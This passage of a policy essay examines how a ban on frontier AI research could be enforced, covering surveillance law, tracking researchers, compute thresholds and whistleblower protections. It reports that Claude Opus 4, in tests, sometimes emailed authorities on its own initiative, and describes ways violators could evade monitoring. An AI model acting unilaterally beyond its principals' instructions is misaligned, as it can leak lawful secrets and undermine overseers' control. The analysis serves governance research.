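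### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

The best-known case for surveillance on the largest scale comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in 2019. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The argument has five steps:

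1. If technology keeps advancing, it may reach a point where devastation becomes extremely likely under the present world order.
2. A few people would cause devastation even at great cost to themselves, so punishment won't deter them.
3. Secrecy, control of materials and greater caution work against some dangerous technologies but not all.
4. If a technology is hugely destructive and easy to use, the police have to stop almost every attempt, which means watching almost everyone.
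5. Such a system takes years to build and the warning might last only days, so governments would have to build it in advance.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. As an illustration, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that, at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

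He offers the argument as one reason in favour of surveillance and does not say whether surveillance would be desirable overall. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

Critics have attacked the first two steps most directly. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the urn makes invention look random. He proposes mapping the technologies that physics allows, finding the black balls and leaving them in the urn. He argues that a good car mechanic can find a fault without knowing every part. But a mechanic works on a machine that already exists, unlike the technologies still in the urn. Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question and claims only that nobody should be confident it is false.

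On the second step, Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, belongs to the undeterrable group. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule creates such people, so oppressive surveillance could enlarge the group it was meant to catch. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is weak evidence. Bostrom also estimates that halving the group would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because for many such technologies the remaining people would be enough to cause the harm.

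These two steps apply rather poorly to AI. Most people tempted to break an AI ban would expect to make money or win a race and would not want to destroy anything, so the prospect of prison would deter many of them.

The third step doesn't yet hold for AI either. Bostrom accepts that restricting materials works well against some threats but fails when the ingredients are widely available. Training a leading model still takes thousands of scarce chips. In practice, he would begin with targeted measures in the riskiest fields, such as tracking key equipment, background checks in certain laboratories and better whistleblower systems.

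The fourth step would harm many innocent people. Bostrom expects that, after the loss of a few cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million worldwide were plotting, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Surveillance also does less about other dangers. David Manheim (2020) describes a civilisation so complex that ordinary failures spread through it, a problem that watching individuals would hardly help solve. Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would do much about races between states, and he names AI as a possible cause of such a race.

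The obvious objection to building the system in advance is that someone will misuse it, a risk Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He answers that starting a careful system in calm times might prevent a worse one from being started in a crisis. The Patriot Act, which greatly widened US surveillance powers, gives his answer some support, since Congress passed it 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

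### Privacy and general searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and requires warrants to specify what officers may search. It was a reaction to the general warrants of British rule, which let officials "search first and develop suspicions later", in the words of a critic quoted in Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026). An enforcer who collected everyone's computing records and then looked for violators would be doing something similar.

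Two cases about mobile phones set the modern limits. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating robberies obtained a suspect's location records from phone companies without a warrant. The records showed his location about 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search, even though a company held them. The Court was concerned that phone companies keep such records on everyone, so police can reconstruct the past movements of someone they had no reason to suspect at the time.

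The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police used a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to find every phone in its location database that had been within 150 metres of the credit union. The database covered over 500 million users and was accurate to about 20 metres. The justices held, by six votes to three, that obtaining even two hours of this data was a search. The majority wrote that access to everyone's movements gives the government a "virtual panopticon".

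American officials therefore can't simply ask phone companies where AI researchers have been. The majority also compared location records to emails and documents stored online, which strengthens the case for requiring a warrant to read a cloud customer's code. The older rule for bank records still stands, so a subpoena would probably be enough for computing bills. However, Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment*, a legal analysis of the ruling, points out that the Court has never fully explained why bank records get less protection than location records.

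An order telling every cloud company to search all its customers' records for signs of a banned training run would be harder to justify. It would resemble a geofence warrant, which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considers unconstitutional in every case. The Supreme Court left the validity of such warrants to the lower courts. Chatrie's lawyers compared the search in his case to entering every flat in a building because one contains drugs. The AI search would be even harder to justify, because the police in Chatrie's case at least knew that a robbery had taken place.

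EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Chatrie in court, calls geofence warrants "dragnet surveillance". The Supreme Court's ruling that a geofence warrant is a search may not help Chatrie himself. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), judges will probably admit the evidence anyway, because the police relied on a warrant in good faith. An agency investigating covert AI work could likewise lose the constitutional argument and keep the evidence, at least the first time.

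Defenders of AI monitoring can argue that most of it would not intrude on private life. A chip registry records serial numbers and addresses, and a power meter can't show that someone visited a psychiatrist. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that even bulk monitoring of communications can be lawful if it is independently approved at the start and supervised throughout, although it found that Britain's system had fallen short.

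### Code and research as protected speech

Researchers share AI methods as papers and code, so a ban on research would also restrict speech. In the best-known precedent, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish the program, the paper describing it, or even his instructions in English.

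In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before it happens. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and that the code was still protected even though a computer could also run it.

*Bernstein* is weaker authority than its fame suggests, because in September 1999 the court's judges voted to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, in an order also titled *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). The government relaxed its rules the next year, and the rehearing never took place. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, while letting judges consider what the code can do.

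Applying these cases to AI in *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads. *Bernstein* did not decide whether object code is speech, so their conclusion about weights rests on analogy rather than precedent. If courts accept it, an enforcer could restrict copying weights more easily than publishing a method.

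Mark and Scher expect judges to treat secrecy rules for AI research as a "classic" prior restraint, which is lawful only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A federal judge imposed such a restraint in 1979, stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. A paper on training efficiency would be harder to block, because its danger depends on what somebody later builds.

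Limits on conduct are easier to defend. A cap on training runs regulates what people do with machines, and an enforcer can use code as evidence of a breach without banning its publication. If a law required approval before publication, as one of Scher's mechanisms would, the Ninth Circuit opinion would require a short fixed deadline, prompt access to a court, and a censor who has to go to court and prove the case. The encryption rules failed this test because officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and an applicant who was refused could not go to court.

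### Academic freedom and lawful work

University researchers have the strongest claim to protection. Mark and Scher find broad precedent for academic freedom and expect commercial research to receive somewhat less protection. This suits enforcers fairly well, because companies have most of the chips.

The harm to lawful work is harder to contain. Evidence in *Bernstein* showed that some people in cryptography had begun to censor themselves for fear of harming later licence applications. In a 2016 study of Wikipedia, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that people read fewer terrorism-related articles, which were legal to read, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. Under an AI research ban, someone improving software for medical scans might drop a promising idea because a reviewer could mistake it for a general training method.

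American courts offer little remedy for this. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that citizens could not sue over army surveillance of political activity if their only complaint was that its existence discouraged them from speaking.

Some of Scher's mechanisms would make self-censorship more likely. At high-risk organisations, inspectors could oversee monitoring software on work devices, and staff might have to register research plans in advance or work in secure rooms without their phones. Such rules are harder to justify for AI researchers than for defence contractors, who already accept comparable ones and can work elsewhere if they dislike them. Many AI researchers entered the field when researchers published their methods freely. Registering plans could give researchers quick advance rulings on what is allowed, which would reduce self-censorship. Scher thinks the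 main benefit of registration would be to prevent accidental violations.

Researchers can also choose to withhold dangerous results. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues did not publish findings that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. According to a history that Mark and Scher quote, German scientists made faulty measurements of their own, ignored graphite and never obtained enough of the alternative, heavy water. Voluntary secrecy raises few constitutional problems, but it works only if nearly everyone takes part. It can also backfire, since the absence of published papers alerted Flyorov to the American bomb project.

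### Tracking researchers' jobs and movements

Article IX of the draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would let inspectors monitor the employment and whereabouts of anyone who once worked on restricted subjects or now works in "adjacent areas". Inspectors would not need to suspect the person of anything. The earlier work was lawful at the time, and "adjacent" could include statistics or chip design.

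Employment records and location records deserve separate treatment. If specialists named their employer on a yearly form, the government would learn little that the tax office doesn't already know, but it could still notice if twenty of them had all left their jobs without explanation. A record of a person's movements is more intrusive, because it can reveal their religion, health and politics. After *Chatrie*, American officials would generally need a warrant to get such a record from a phone or app company, and having trained language models in 2025 is not probable cause to suspect someone of a crime. A treaty would not change this, because American courts do not let treaties override the Bill of Rights.

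Officials might try to avoid the warrant requirement by buying location data from commercial brokers. *Chatrie* does not address whether the government may do this, as Just Security notes. They might also cite the Supreme Court rulings that allow some searches without individual suspicion for "special needs" beyond ordinary policing, such as drug tests for railway workers after accidents. But in *Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) the Court rejected roadside drug checkpoints because their main purpose was to catch ordinary criminals, and a programme to catch people breaking a research ban would seem to have much the same purpose.

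Consent is a safer basis for surveillance. Holders of security clearances already agree to report foreign travel, and governments could pay AI researchers to accept similar terms. The International Science and Technology Center, mentioned in a note to the draft treaty, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. Its grants also gave foreign governments a legitimate reason to know where those scientists worked.

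Another note to the draft, by contrast, suggests that states might extend the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence at humanity's expense. If such a charge were possible, even an innocent researcher might refuse to talk to inspectors.

### Repression and control of the monitoring body

A government that wanted to silence a critic in the technology industry could call the critic's work restricted research and use that as an excuse to read messages, question colleagues and seize computers. Scher lists political repression among the major risks of the mechanisms he proposes. Democracies have abused such powers too. In the 1970s a US Senate inquiry found that the FBI had started investigating Martin Luther King out of a supposed concern about communist influence, then bugged his hotel rooms and tried to discredit him. In a country without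 independent courts, the government could cite an international treaty to justify repression it already practises.

The risk to civil liberties varies a lot between methods. Scher considers whistleblower programmes hard to misuse. A government that wanted to persecute a dissident would get little help from a power meter in a data centre, and much more from interviews, searches of private computers and travel records.

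The monitoring body could become dangerous. Under Article IX, researchers who accidentally made a forbidden discovery would report it, and the reports would go to the body's research division. Over time, that division would build up a collection of prohibited AI methods. If the body could also switch off chips remotely, it would control who could use AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that verification could centralise information and power, and advises caution with devices that can both monitor and enforce.

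Part of the answer is to leave trade secrets where they are and send the international body only the findings. Supporters of a ban can also argue that a successful covert project would concentrate power even more, by giving it to whichever company or state had broken the rules.

### Would a narrow regime have to widen?

Limiting the scope of monitoring is the most valuable safeguard because it leaves nearly everyone alone. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to large projects to avoid intruding on smaller ones. But the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling. The table is based on the assumptions that a dangerous model needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today and that this requirement will keep falling threefold each year, the rate reported by Scher and colleagues.

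| Years from now | H100-equivalents needed | Who would have to be watched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | Owners of large data centres |
| 2 | 1,100 | Owners of sites cooled like a hospital |
| 4 | 120 | Anyone with a shipping container of chips |
| 6 | 14 | Small companies and university departments |
| 8 | 1.5 | Owners of one or two powerful machines |

After about six years, the model would need fewer than 16 H100-equivalents, the amount that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone own unmonitored. The enforcer would then have to lower the limit or leave the model uncontrolled. Bostrom's argument would also apply better to AI each year, as the necessary ingredients became common.

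Supporters of a research ban can reply that computing needs fall largely because of research, which the ban is meant to stop. If a ban slowed the fall to 1.2-fold a year, computing needs would take about 35 years to drop from 10,000 to 16. But the privacy of people who own small computers would then depend on restricting researchers. The ban would also be hard to enforce without watching small clusters, where much of the research can be done, or the people who use them.

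A government could also keep the narrow limit instead of widening surveillance, and accept that some projects will get through. It would still stop the largest ones, and the delay may be worthwhile. But the limit would provide less protection every year, and officials would want to lower it after every scare. Legislators could write the limit into the statute, so that lowering it would at least require a public vote.

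### Judges, software, auditors and expiry dates

Judicial approval works best when the judge controls each step. In *Chatrie*, the police and Google decided between themselves whose data to examine more closely, and NC Criminal Law reports that Justice Jackson would have held the search unlawful for that reason. A warrant for computing records could require officials to return to the judge before learning any customer's name.

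A judge who hears only from the government is a weaker check on surveillance than one who hears both sides. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually hears only from the government, approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2006. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the government's applications to the court to monitor one former campaign adviser.

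There is a good legal argument for automated review. The Supreme Court held in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) that a drug dog's sniff around a lawfully stopped car is not a search, because it reveals only contraband. By the same reasoning, a program that read a company's code and reported only prohibited methods might not be conducting a search. However, experts will disagree about what counts as restricted research, so the program would sometimes expose lawful work. If 5,000 researchers each submitted ten pieces of code a day and the program wrongly flagged 1 per cent, human reviewers would read 500 innocent submissions daily. The *Chatrie* majority was also worried about the government having access to the whole database, even if an officer looks at very little of it.

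Bostrom suggests dividing control so that the system operates only if several independent parties agree, and each party sees only what it needs. Baker and colleagues propose something similar for enforcement. Divided control protects people against one government acting alone, but it does little for someone all the governments dislike. Under the draft treaty, it would also let the United States or China shield its own violators.

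The American phone-records programme tested two safeguards, independent audit and expiry dates. In 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress had renewed the law behind the programme several times before Snowden's leak made the programme public, but it ended the bulk collection in 2015, when the law was next due to expire. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of the board's members, leaving it without a quorum, so auditors of an AI regime would need stronger protection from removal.

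Expiry dates suit powers to question or track people better than they suit a chip registry. Those powers restrict liberty more, and a violator could wait for a registry to lapse if its expiry date were known.

### Watching AI systems instead of people

As AI systems take over more of the research, inspectors could monitor them instead of people, which Scher argues would raise fewer legal and moral objections. Under current American law an AI system has no privacy rights of its own, and Mark and Scher doubt that judges would give it free-speech rights. Inspectors could use software to read everything an AI agent writes, which few human employees would tolerate. AI companies already scan their models' conversations for prohibited uses.

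Most AI systems work for somebody, however, and a chatbot's records may contain a customer's medical questions, legal problems or unpublished ideas. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use AI to produce. After *Chatrie*, a judge could well treat stored conversations like emails. A company that scans them on government orders might also count as the government's agent, as Chatrie's lawyers argued Google did. An enforcer could avoid much of this legal risk by scanning only AI agents with access to training code and enough chips to run experiments.

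Scanning also misses the people it is most meant to catch because, as Scher notes, it works only on chips the enforcer already monitors. A violator with a copied model and a few hidden machines would escape, while the software kept scanning the conversations of honest customers.

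## Would insiders speak up, and could they do so safely?

A violator who hides a few machines still has to trust everyone who works with them. An engineer on a covert project can say what the chips are computing, which no satellite image or power bill can show. The engineer may also know who approved the work, which account ran it and where the logs are. *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators (Ganz and Koch, 2026), reports that whistleblowers in other industries expose 40 per cent of detected fraud, compared with 16.5 per cent for internal audits. Because these shares exclude undetected fraud, they are weak evidence of how often insiders stay silent.

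### How many people would know?

Developers of leading models have usually credited hundreds of people. The figures for GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 come from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and the others from Scher and colleagues.

| Model | Released | Named contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 287 |
| Gemini (Google) | 2023 | 1,254 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | 529 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 199 |
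| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 2025 | 168 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2025 | 470 |

These models are now old, and each developer decides whom to credit. OpenAI's list for GPT-4 leaves out the Microsoft staff who designed the computers it trained on. The lists probably also omit builders, maintenance workers and suppliers. But the group that a project cannot do without is smaller. OpenAI labelled only 85 of the 287 people "core contributors", and in 2025 the head of an Amazon AI laboratory said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to build a leading model with a huge computing budget.

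Which of these people would notice a violation depends on what the violator is hiding. Baker and colleagues work through the possibilities:

| Violation | Who would know |
|---|---|
| False declarations about a declared project | Researchers and engineers on the project, the managers or officials who ordered the deception, and specialists who fool the monitoring equipment |
| Undeclared work at a known data centre | All of the above, and the staff who run the data centre |
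| A hidden data centre | All of the above, and construction, maintenance and security workers, suppliers of chips and power, and finance, purchasing and legal staff |

Hiding a project often requires more people. A state that put a data centre under water to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how. To tamper with monitoring hardware, it would need hardware-security researchers. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed thought there were only 100 to 200 of them in the United States, counting graduate students. An enforcer could contact most of a group that size and ask whether anyone had offered them unusual work.

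A small research project, however, may be known only to its members. A team testing a new training method on eight chips needs no builders or data-centre staff.

### The chance that at least one person reports

Suppose *n* people know about a project and each independently has the same chance *p* of reporting it. Each person stays silent with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same formula gives the chance of finding a false record by random checks.

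| People who know | Chance of a report if *p* = 1% | Chance of a report if *p* = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 30 | 26% | 60% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% |
| 300 | 95% | More than 99.9% |

(Andrew Quinn, a writer who favours paying informants, misprints the formula in a post from April 2025, but the post's figures are right.)

Nobody knows what *p* would be for a covert AI project, and it should include only reports that come in time to matter. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers they studied first spoke up within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is fast enough to expose a data centre that takes a year to build. But a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 H100s takes two or three days, so a report about the run itself would probably come after it had finished.

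The assumption that people decide independently whether to report is more doubtful than any particular value of *p*. People on the same project hear the same managers' speeches and face the same security officers. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a project's staff are all too loyal or too frightened to report it, and that otherwise each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so. Each person's average chance of reporting is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one report from 100 people drops from 63 to 43 per cent, and adding more people can never raise it above 50 per cent.

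### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its own programme. From 1974 much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of research institutes and factories that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports that it had 52 sites and probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with another 15,000 at Defence Ministry sites. Other estimates are lower, including one mentioned by the Federation of American Scientists of more than 40,000 workers, including 9,000 scientists.

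Western governments had grounds for suspicion after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* describes how Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. But the West learned how large the programme was only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. He said it was ten times the size American and British intelligence had estimated.

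The formula fails badly here. If each of 50,000 people had independently had a 1 per cent chance of speaking out over those 15 years, the chance that none of them did would be less than 1 in 10²⁰⁰. For there to be a 50 per cent chance of silence, *p* would have to be about 1 in 72,000. Many of the staff probably knew too little to report anything, since some of the sites were garages and workshops. But even if only the 9,000 scientists understood the purpose of the work, *p* would still have to be about 1 in 13,000.

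Part of the explanation may be that few people were listening. Davis recalls that Western governments closed intelligence desks after the convention, and that a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous" in 1979. An earlier informant might have struggled to find anyone who believed them, and some may have spoken to agencies that have never disclosed it.

Biopreparat is a good guide to what a closed state could hide, but less so for a company. Soviet scientists could seldom travel, had no safe way to contact foreigners, and lived under a secret police force that watched for leaks, whereas an engineer in San Francisco can call a journalist. AI researchers may also fear the results of their own project, which Scher and colleagues regard as a reason to expect more reports.

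British and American experts first visited Biopreparat in January 1991, some 15 months after Pasechnik spoke, and found stripped laboratories and freshly cleaned production tanks. The two governments became much more confident in his account in 1992, when Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, left for the United States and confirmed it. In *Biohazard*, Alibekov, now calling himself Alibek, writes that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the programme. Curveball's story about Iraq never had that kind of corroboration.

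### Loyalty, fear and compartments

People can stay loyal despite serious doubts if they believe the other side is cheating too. According to Davis, the Soviet Union never believed that the United States would be foolish enough to give up its biological weapons. Alibekov toured former American weapons sites in December 1991, saw that the programme had ended, and left his job soon afterwards. A state running a secret AI project would have good reason to tell its staff that its rival had one too. Visits and published inspection results could therefore encourage insiders in both countries to speak up.

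Leaders can also give their own staff permission to speak. Scher cites a 1973 order in which James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, told all employees to report any activity outside the agency's charter. A president could send the same message by publicly declaring that taking part in a covert AI project is a crime, even on a superior's orders, though a president running such a project might make the same declaration.

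Beri and Baker randomly selected 30 cases, dating from 1978 to 2020, from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also had a grudge.

| What happened or what they feared | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation of some kind | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
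| Harmed their career | 43–57% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Had feared retaliation | 43–83% |
| Had doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |

The ranges reflect missing information. Three of the four people known to have received death threats worked for private companies. The sample is seriously limited, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, because it includes only people who reported, and mostly famous ones. It can show what whistleblowers had to overcome, but it cannot be used to estimate *p* because it leaves out the colleagues who kept quiet.

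A state can punish an informant more harshly than a company can. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs and a description of the country's secret weapons work. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison.

Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first took their concerns to someone inside the organisation. Reporting internally is sensible if the violation might be a mistake, but in a deliberate covert project it would warn the managers and identify the person asking questions. An enforcer should therefore make sure potential informants know they can report outside the organisation first.

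A violator can also limit what each person knows. If ten people understand the whole project and a hundred others see only fragments, the relevant *n* may be ten. A technician who replaces broken chips may believe the chips are serving customers. But restricting knowledge this way slows the work, because researchers improve their methods partly by discussing failures. It also leaves some people with fragments that don't match the official story. If a company has declared 2,000 chips, someone who maintained 4,000 can report that without knowing what the others were for.

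### When AI systems replace the staff

If AI systems took over the jobs of 90 people in a team of 100, the chance of at least one human report, at *p* = 1 per cent per person, would fall from 63 to 10 per cent. Scher points out that AI systems are also easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, especially when they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain in any large project, such as its leaders, the crews who build and maintain data centres, and the staff who supervise the AI systems. A project with only its leaders left would be close to the worst case for an enforcer, because leaders have the most to lose from a report.

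Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report any they encounter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* similarly proposes that states agree that their models must not help anyone break a treaty, and that inspectors confirm this by re-running parts of the training. The behaviour is technically plausible. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the authorities when it had evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to email and an instruction to take initiative.

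Such a model would be hard to rely on, because the violator could train the behaviour out or disconnect the model from the outside world. Baker and colleagues reply that someone would have to do the retraining, which adds another person who might talk. That is true, but the retraining may take only one or two people, chosen for their loyalty.

The formula is also not reassuring here, because a thousand copies of one model are not independent witnesses, and a change that silences one copy silences them all. False reports would also multiply across copies. If AI models working as engineers handled a million tasks a day and wrongly reported one in 10,000, the enforcer would receive 100 false reports daily. Some of these would expose the secrets of lawful projects that the model had misunderstood. A safer design would let the model send its report only to an inspector's protected computer at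 the same site, where a person could check it before anything left the building.

### A room the employer cannot watch

Encrypted messages protect an informant only if nobody is watching the keyboard. Tools such as Tor, which hides the route a message takes across the internet, don't help a person whose computer the employer has tampered with or whose desk is under a camera. A determined state could also block the message or change it. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that staff report in person, as follows:

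1. The employer gives inspectors a list of the staff who do relevant work.
2. The inspectors look for missing names and impostors. They compare the list with publications and social media, consider whether the team is a normal size, and check that people have the knowledge their jobs require.
3. Everyone on the list regularly visits an office near the workplace that the inspectors keep secure.
4. All visits last equally long, whether or not the visitor has anything to report.
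5. Visitors read what the employer has declared about their own work, and say whether it matches what they know.
6. They may report a suspected violation, within limits that both sides have agreed in advance.

Routine visits to the office by all staff protect informants. If only worried employees went, an employer could identify them by watching who visited. When everyone goes, and each visit lasts half an hour whatever is discussed, the employer can't tell from the visits who reported something. The system would need few people to run it. Four half-hour visits a year by each of 300 staff come to 600 hours, about a third of one person's working year, though two people would have to be present.

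The second person is there because of the fifth step. The employer doesn't want inspectors to read its training code, and the inspectors don't want the employer to see how a visitor reacts to a declaration. Baker and colleagues suggest putting the declarations on an ordinary computer used for nothing else. A representative of each side stays in the room, and neither can see the screen. The inspectors may take only a hash of the files, which they compare with the hash of the declarations they received elsewhere. If the hashes match, the employer has not shown its staff one version and the inspectors another.

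Inspectors could also expose the informant by acting too quickly. If they raid a storage room that only three people knew about, the employer has three suspects. It is better to first find another lead to the same evidence, such as the removal company's invoice. When the information is urgent and there is no other lead, the enforcer should tell the informant what risk a raid would create.

Two weaknesses are harder to fix. Baker and colleagues concede that a project with strong compartments and loyal staff might send every accomplice to the office to lie. The scheme also depends on the employer's cooperation, so it would work for a declared company but not for a secret military site, whose staff would not appear on any list. It might still expose such a site indirectly, since colleagues would notice if a known specialist stopped coming to work, and a chip supplier's engineers could report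 an odd delivery. The largest suppliers, including TSMC and Amazon's cloud business, employ around 100,000 people each. Inspectors could invite only the most relevant employees and leave the rest to use Tor, which may be good enough for people who aren't being watched closely.

### Point to the evidence, and leave the weights alone

Copying the weights or training code as proof is usually a mistake for an employee who has decided to report. The copy could spread the model that the restriction was meant to stop, and taking it would give the employer a genuine crime to complain about. Transferring hundreds of gigabytes is also likely to set off a security alarm, whereas a conversation leaves no trace on the company's network.

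The copy would probably be weaker evidence than the original as well, and an investigator who knows where the original is can seize it. A useful report is therefore specific about places, dates and names:

- the account that ran the job, and roughly when
- the system that keeps the log, and how soon it deletes old entries
- any backup outside the company's control
- who approved the work and who else saw it
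- what the employee saw directly, as opposed to what a colleague said

Baker and colleagues propose a similar limit in the rules of the secure office. Staff could describe a violation in general terms and say where to look, but could not hand over digital copies of models, data or code unless technical safeguards kept them confidential. The parties would also agree on which questions inspectors may ask. If an inspector tried to extract trade secrets, the employee could tell the employer, who could complain.

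The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The act doesn't mention foreign inspectors and doesn't excuse hacking or the disclosure of classified information.

Evidence left in place may disappear, as it did at Biopreparat. As a compromise, an employee who already has lawful access to a log might give the inspectors only its hash, so that they could detect any later change. A hash cannot restore a file that the employer has deleted, so the enforcer still needs to move quickly.

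### Current whistleblower laws and their gaps

No law now in force protects someone for reporting a breach of an AI research ban, because no such ban exists. Existing protections cover other dangers and other offences:

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Main gap for covert AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Special protection only for some safety staff, and only for certain kinds of danger |
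| EU whistleblower rules | In force | Member states keep control of national-security matters |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill, still in committee in June | Gives no protection unless Congress passes it |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Proposal | No state has adopted it |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who report that a developer's activities pose a catastrophic risk. According to Ganz and Koch, this is a foreseeable risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also arise in one of several listed ways, such as help with making biological weapons. Ganz and Koch would drop this list. A secret training run is not on it, so an engineer reporting one would have to explain what the finished model might do.

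The new protection also covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing critical safety risks, so a data-centre electrician who found an undeclared hall full of chips would not qualify. California's older whistleblower law may help, since it covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law, including US chip export rules.

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers a wider range of people, including contractors, job applicants and suppliers' staff. Whoever receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and say what happened to it within three months. These deadlines address one of the most common reasons people stay silent, the belief that nothing will happen. The EU's AI Act extends the directive's protection to people who report breaches of the Act, and the AI Office has opened what Ganz and Koch describe as the world's first specialised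 channel for reporting such breaches. But the Act does not apply to AI built solely for military or national-security purposes, so it would not cover a government's own secret project.

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect people who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss about AI. According to Legisletter's summary of the bill, *S. 1792*, a worker who suffered retaliation could win back the job and twice the lost pay.

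Double back pay would not cover everything an AI engineer could lose. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in shares or similar rights. Existing laws don't specify whether an employer has to restore that equity. Foreign staff whose visas depend on the job may also have to leave the country before a court hears their case. Ganz and Koch propose letting them stay temporarily if they had a reasonable basis for reporting.

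The people most likely to notice a violation may also lack legal protection. Safety testers report problems every day as part of their job, and in some states an employer can argue that such reports are ordinary work and therefore unprotected. Outside testing companies may have no protection. Ganz and Koch recommend covering both groups explicitly.

Non-disclosure agreements can silence people even when the law would let them speak. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive non-disclosure and severance agreements discourages staff from going to the government. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company risked losing equity they had already earned. American courts generally won't enforce a contract that forbids reporting a crime to the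 authorities, but an employee who has signed one may not know that, and may not want to pay a lawyer to find out. A cheap remedy would be to state in the statute that such clauses are void and to repeat this in a yearly notice to staff.

### Reporting on one's own government

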